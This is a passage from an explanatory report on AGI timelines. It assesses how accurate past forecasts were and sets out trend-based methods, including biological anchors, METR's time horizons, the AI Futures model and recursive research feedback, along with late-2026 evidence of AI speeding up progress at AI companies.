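Todd found that the other groups all underestimated progress, superforecasters and the general public most and AI experts somewhat less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts, some made as a member of the institute's panel, were also too low. He expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 32% at the end of 2026, but it was already 40% at the end of 2025.

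He gives two reasons for his mistakes. The first is that AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he expected progress to slow about halfway back to the earlier trend, but it kept its new speed. The second is that he misjudged how scores rise on a difficult test. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4%, an equal step from 10% would take it to 20%, but he had expected closer to 12%.

Todd's long list of misses is weaker evidence than it seems. Ten misses may reflect only one mistake, because forecasters who didn't expect the faster trend to last would get nearly every benchmark wrong. Forecasters also got some important things right. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

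A group that expected faster progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI graded the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most respondents had heard about the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
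| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Participants made larger errors about revenue and public concern than about the tests. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But revenue grew almost fivefold, and many participants expected it only to double or triple. Even from the correct starting figure, that would have given at most about $19 billion. Participants also expected the public to worry about technology much more than it did.

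One of the misses by the institute's panel was a forecast that looked too low almost immediately. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

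The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The superforecasters' date of 2028 was closer to this trend.

### Why short-range accuracy is weak evidence about AGI

These misses are a reason to bring the panel's dates forward, but not necessarily by much. Someone who expects AI to master every current benchmark by 2028 can still expect AGI decades later if she thinks benchmarks measure little of what a job requires. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil. They disagree much less about benchmark scores than about how closely those scores track progress towards AGI.

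Checking forecasts against results helps us judge between two views only if the views predict different things. Suppose an observer thinks a group expecting AGI soon and a group expecting it late are equally likely to be right. If the first group gave a 60% chance of a score that a model then achieved, and the second gave 40%, the observer should now favour the first by 60% to 40%. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

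Revenue might separate the two views better, since customers pay for work, not test scores. Revenue was higher than a group of unusually optimistic forecasters had expected, but tools that help workers without replacing them can also produce high revenue.

Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could judge those 60 days ahead. The panel's dates for AGI were two decades after its survey, which is much further ahead than 300 days. Forecasters become good by making many predictions and learning from the results, but they can't do that with AGI because it will arrive at most once.

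The institute's 2022 tournament gives a further reason for caution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules: predict no change, or predict that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The same rules would be a poor guide to AGI if it comes from a sudden change in the speed of progress.

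Forecasters' reactions to such a change in November 2026 show how much they rely on outside confirmation. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because of help from AI, and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, moved its date for an AI that can do all AI research to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi objected that forecasters should have moved their dates months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the same acceleration. The companies had a commercial reason to say so, but METR's estimate supported them.

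## Dates computed from trends and models

Some researchers calculate a date for AGI with a formula or a simulation, which lets others see and change the assumptions behind it. The first calculations compared computers with the human brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and predicted AGI by 2010, a date he moved to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

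### Biological anchors

Training a model takes far more computation than running it for a second. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated how much training compute transformative AI would need:

1. She took the brain to perform roughly 10^15 operations a second.
2. She used this to set several "anchors", or possible amounts of training compute. The lowest is the computation one brain does while its owner grows up. A billion seconds, or about 32 years, at 10^15 operations a second gives 10^24 FLOP. The highest is the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP. The others lie in between.
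3. She gave each anchor a probability, such as 5% for the lifetime anchor and 10% for evolution, and kept 10% for the possibility that none of them would be enough.
4. She projected how much effective compute a company could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed about as often, and that the largest budget would double every two years up to a ceiling.
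5. For each year, she added up the probability of all the requirements that a company could meet by then. The total reached 50% around 2050.

The estimated date depends heavily on the choice of anchor because the anchors differ so much. Under these assumptions, affordable effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a requirement 1,000 times higher delays AGI by almost eight years. Once budgets reach their ceiling, growth falls to about 1.7-fold a year, and the same increase delays AGI by more than twelve years. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, and compute would take 43 years to grow that much at the faster rate and 71 at the slower one.

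Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, by the DeepMind estimate given earlier. At that rate, the factor of 1,000 takes only three years to cover. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. A later model by Tom Davidson, which added the automation of AI research, also gave 2040 at first. With newer figures for compute and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

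Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected in 2021 that engineers may use methods unlike the brain's, which could need vastly more or less computation. This is a serious problem for any forecast based on a single anchor. Cotra's wide range of anchors partly allows for it, but also spreads her forecast over most of a century.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the "Direct Approach", which uses scaling laws rather than comparisons with the brain to estimate how much compute a language model would need before a judge could no longer tell its writing from a person's. Each token gives the judge a little evidence, equal on average to the part of the model's loss that scaling could still remove.

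The removable loss of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is about 0.25 per token. A perfect judge who wants to be 99% sure needs about 4.6 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 99), which 18 tokens provide. To keep the judge from reaching that certainty for 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper, the model's removable loss would have to fall by a factor of 540. If each hundredfold increase in compute halves this loss, that would take roughly 10^42 FLOP, more than Cotra's estimate for all of evolution.

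Human judges miss most of the clues that distinguish a model's text from a scientist's. If a judge needs 50 times as much text as an ideal judge would, the requirement falls by a factor of about 100 billion, to about 10^31 FLOP, but that multiplier of 50 is uncertain. Barnett and Besiroglu treated their result as an upper limit, since a model could do a scientist's job without writing exactly as scientists do.

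### Estimates from the age of the field

In 2021 Davidson tried to work out what someone should believe who knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI. He called the result a semi-informative prior. In its simplest form, each year of research is an attempt with the same unknown chance of success, and every failure lowers the estimate of that chance:

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (N + number of failed years)

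Here 1/N is the chance that the forecaster would have given the very first year. Counting from 1956, when the field began, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The chance of AGI by 2036 was then:

| Chance in the first year | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

The first row uses a standard rule for estimating an unknown probability, but it implies that researchers had an even chance of building AGI in 1956. Davidson preferred a chance of 1 in 300, after looking at how often ambitious research goals succeed. He then counted researchers and computing power as well as years, because far more of both went into AI in 2020 than in 1960. This raised his central estimate to 8% by 2036. He deliberately left out how capable AI has become, so the low result is a starting point for a forecast rather than an argument against an early date.

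### Measuring models by the length of tasks

METR's time horizons supply the evidence that Davidson left out. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that benchmarks usually saturate too quickly for anyone to draw a long trend through their scores. METR combined three sets of tasks and measured them all by the time each task takes a skilled person. The shortest take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest in the original set are research problems on which experts spend eight hours.

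METR lets a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These values imply a β of about 0.58. On this curve, Opus 4.5 would complete 43% of eight-hour tasks and 97% of one-minute tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds or less.

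METR has since added longer tasks and removed faulty ones, which raised the figure for Opus 4.5 somewhat. The main results are:

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
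| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values predate a March 2026 correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Few of those tasks are that long, so one extra success or failure can change the estimate a great deal. The Decoder reports that the upper end of the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 exceeded 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

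METR first estimated, from models released between 2019 and early 2025, that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates are close to four months, which means eightfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning is becoming more expensive, which is much the same reason Toby Ord gives.

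### From 16 hours to a year of work

The table shows when a model would complete tasks that take a full-time employee a year, or about 2,000 hours, if the trend continued from Mythos Preview, counting from April 2026.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 7 | 28 months (August 2028) | 49 months (May 2030) |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 9.3 | 37 months (May 2029) | 65 months (September 2031) |

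Nobody has shown that a work-year is the right target. A month might be enough, since managers usually divide work into smaller pieces, and the earliest date in the table would then be mid-2027. If the target is a forty-year career, that date becomes mid-2030. As long as growth stays exponential, changing the target moves the date fairly little.

The required success rate makes a larger difference. Opus 4.5's curve implies a 99% horizon of seven seconds. Reaching 2,000 hours would take 20 more doublings, which at four months each would end in mid-2032. This estimate is very rough, because METR's tasks can't measure 99% reliability well and β may change. Requiring 99% may also be too strict, because few people complete 99% of their year-long projects. But a model that fails half the time is useful mainly where somebody can easily recognise the failures.

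The difference between METR's tasks and ordinary jobs is even harder to quantify. In METR's original study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix problems in it. A 16-hour horizon may therefore correspond to only one to three hours of work by an employee who knows the project.

Results also vary between kinds of software work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on tasks whose results are easy to check, and two or three times shorter than METR's on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. That is a gap of 40 to 60 times, or nearly two years of progress if horizons double every four months. Redwood's writer had expected horizons on the easily checked tasks to be only about four times METR's figure.

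*Second Thoughts* argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The newer doubling times are weaker evidence against those forecasts. The main point still holds, because a trend in software tasks does not show how well models will manage staff or treat patients.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project tries to use METR's trend to forecast when AI will automate AI research. Its work began with the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI takes over research at a leading company in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Their model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Eli Lifland put his median at 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model.

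The model that replaced it in December 2025 has three stages:

1. **Coding.** The model estimates when a company will have an automated coder, AI that it would keep in preference to all its human software engineers. METR's trend determines how much effective compute this takes.
2. **Research taste.** Researchers also have to choose directions, select experiments and interpret the results. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes all the company's human researchers unnecessary.
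3. **Self-improvement.** AI now does all the research. In some simulations it becomes superintelligent within months, while in others progress fades until the company gets more chips.

The forecasters run the model many times with different values for uncertain inputs. Growth in chips or staff may slow, which would delay the first stage, or AI may speed up its own development, which would bring that stage forward. The time horizon may also grow faster than any exponential. The AI Futures Project argues that it eventually must, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon.

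In June 2025, the pseudonymous critic titotal challenged this last assumption in the original model. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only 40 months. An AI with a 16-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 21 months, and one with a one-second horizon would get there in 36, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumption and hardly on what AI can do now.

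Lifland accepted several of titotal's detailed corrections but still defended faster-than-exponential growth as plausible. His argument supports such growth at some point, but doesn't explain why it would begin at a horizon of 16 hours rather than 16,000. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have since conceded much of this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They call the weaknesses of the METR anchor huge, because people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve and no one knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder.

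They therefore added two other anchors in August 2026. The first is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how often the remainder doubles, and extend the trend to the level they expect from an automated coder. For example, an uplift of 1.5 leaves a remainder of 0.5, which five doublings would raise to 16, for an uplift of 17.

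The second anchor is revenue. In December 2025 the leading companies earned about $20 billion a year, and revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project admits that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off. So far growth has accelerated. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts it at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The later stagnation at OpenAI shows that such a trend can change quickly.

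The project has moved its dates both earlier and later. The December 2025 model's date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than its predecessor's, mostly because the forecasters had improved how they modelled research automation and less because of new evidence about AI. Lifland's median date for an automated coder was then mid-2032. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085.

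By April 2026 the median had moved to mid-2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the changes to the faster METR trend and the strong performance of new models. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

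Second Thoughts objected to *AI 2027* on different grounds. The forecasters had scored events as moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, but that figure came largely from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The uplift from AI, which drives the scenario, was only 17% of the predicted level. A reply pointed out that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction, which was a fair answer on commercial value but did not explain the low uplift.

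### When progress feeds on itself

AI systems that do AI research can speed up AI progress. This research feedback can either grow or die out. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI, but each further gain takes more research than the last, as in the earlier growth models.

A simple model shows why the balance matters. Suppose AI does all the research with a fixed number of chips, and doubling the total research done so far doubles AI's research ability r times. If the first doubling of ability takes six months, later ones take:

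| Total doublings | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 44 months | 30 months | 23 months |
| 10 | 148 months | 60 months | 35 months |

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1, even with AI doing all the work. Estimates of r for different kinds of software fall on both sides of 1, so a modest error in measuring it can change an estimate from twelve years to three. A September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, uses the term "intelligence explosion" for AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham at METR have modelled whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

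Experiments need chips as well as researchers, which limits how much faster research gets when researchers become more productive. If labour has an exponent of 0.28 in a formula like the earlier one for economic output, making every researcher twelve times as productive only doubles the pace of research. People can also be a bottleneck. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude spends around 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for human input. Removing the wait entirely could make those sessions up to five times as fast, which gives a company a strong reason to take people out of the process.

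### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic grades its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, AI either did large pieces under close direction or worked with more autonomy. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

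OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. By November, according to Pistillo and colleagues, the company's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour, though how much the agents run is a poor guide to how much they discover.

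In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that public data showed no such explosion. On his reading, OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on real research tasks taken from the company's own work. If AI were already transforming research, one would expect those scores to be among the first to show it.

Output figures suggest the opposite but are hard to convert into research progress. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers that each researcher's effective output had more than doubled, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives twice the research. Others at METR disagree.

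Surveys of employees are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and coarse questions of a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and noted that people are bad at judging their own speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's best internal model were saying it made them about twelve times as productive.

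METR's own investigation, published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far. Its researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of it.

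The finding differs from Anthropic's September finding partly because METR included newer models that the company had not released. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and that the underlying rate did not change. He thinks the internal models make that argument untenable.

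Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the public version was released. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it would give other developers a road map. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

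### The November 2026 revision

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If this is right, it answers the objection about low uplift. Their new date of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. They used several methods:

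| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in speed per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

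The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for these dates than it would be if they were independent. Most rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff have reported about themselves, and an error in either would change the dates in several rows. The last row also comes from unusual runs of the model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of runs had a speed-up that large by November. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

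The model gave this observation such a low probability that there is good reason to doubt the model, and the forecasters say they haven't reached strong conclusions about where it went wrong. The observation may also be wrong. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the low figure METR mentions, and AI accounts for 80% of it, then AI is speeding up progress only about 1.2 times, and there is much less to explain. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

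Lifland and colleagues give a separate 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That forecast requires a further step from skill at AI research to skill at all other desk work. A year earlier, the AI Futures Project had described this step as a very rough part of its model.
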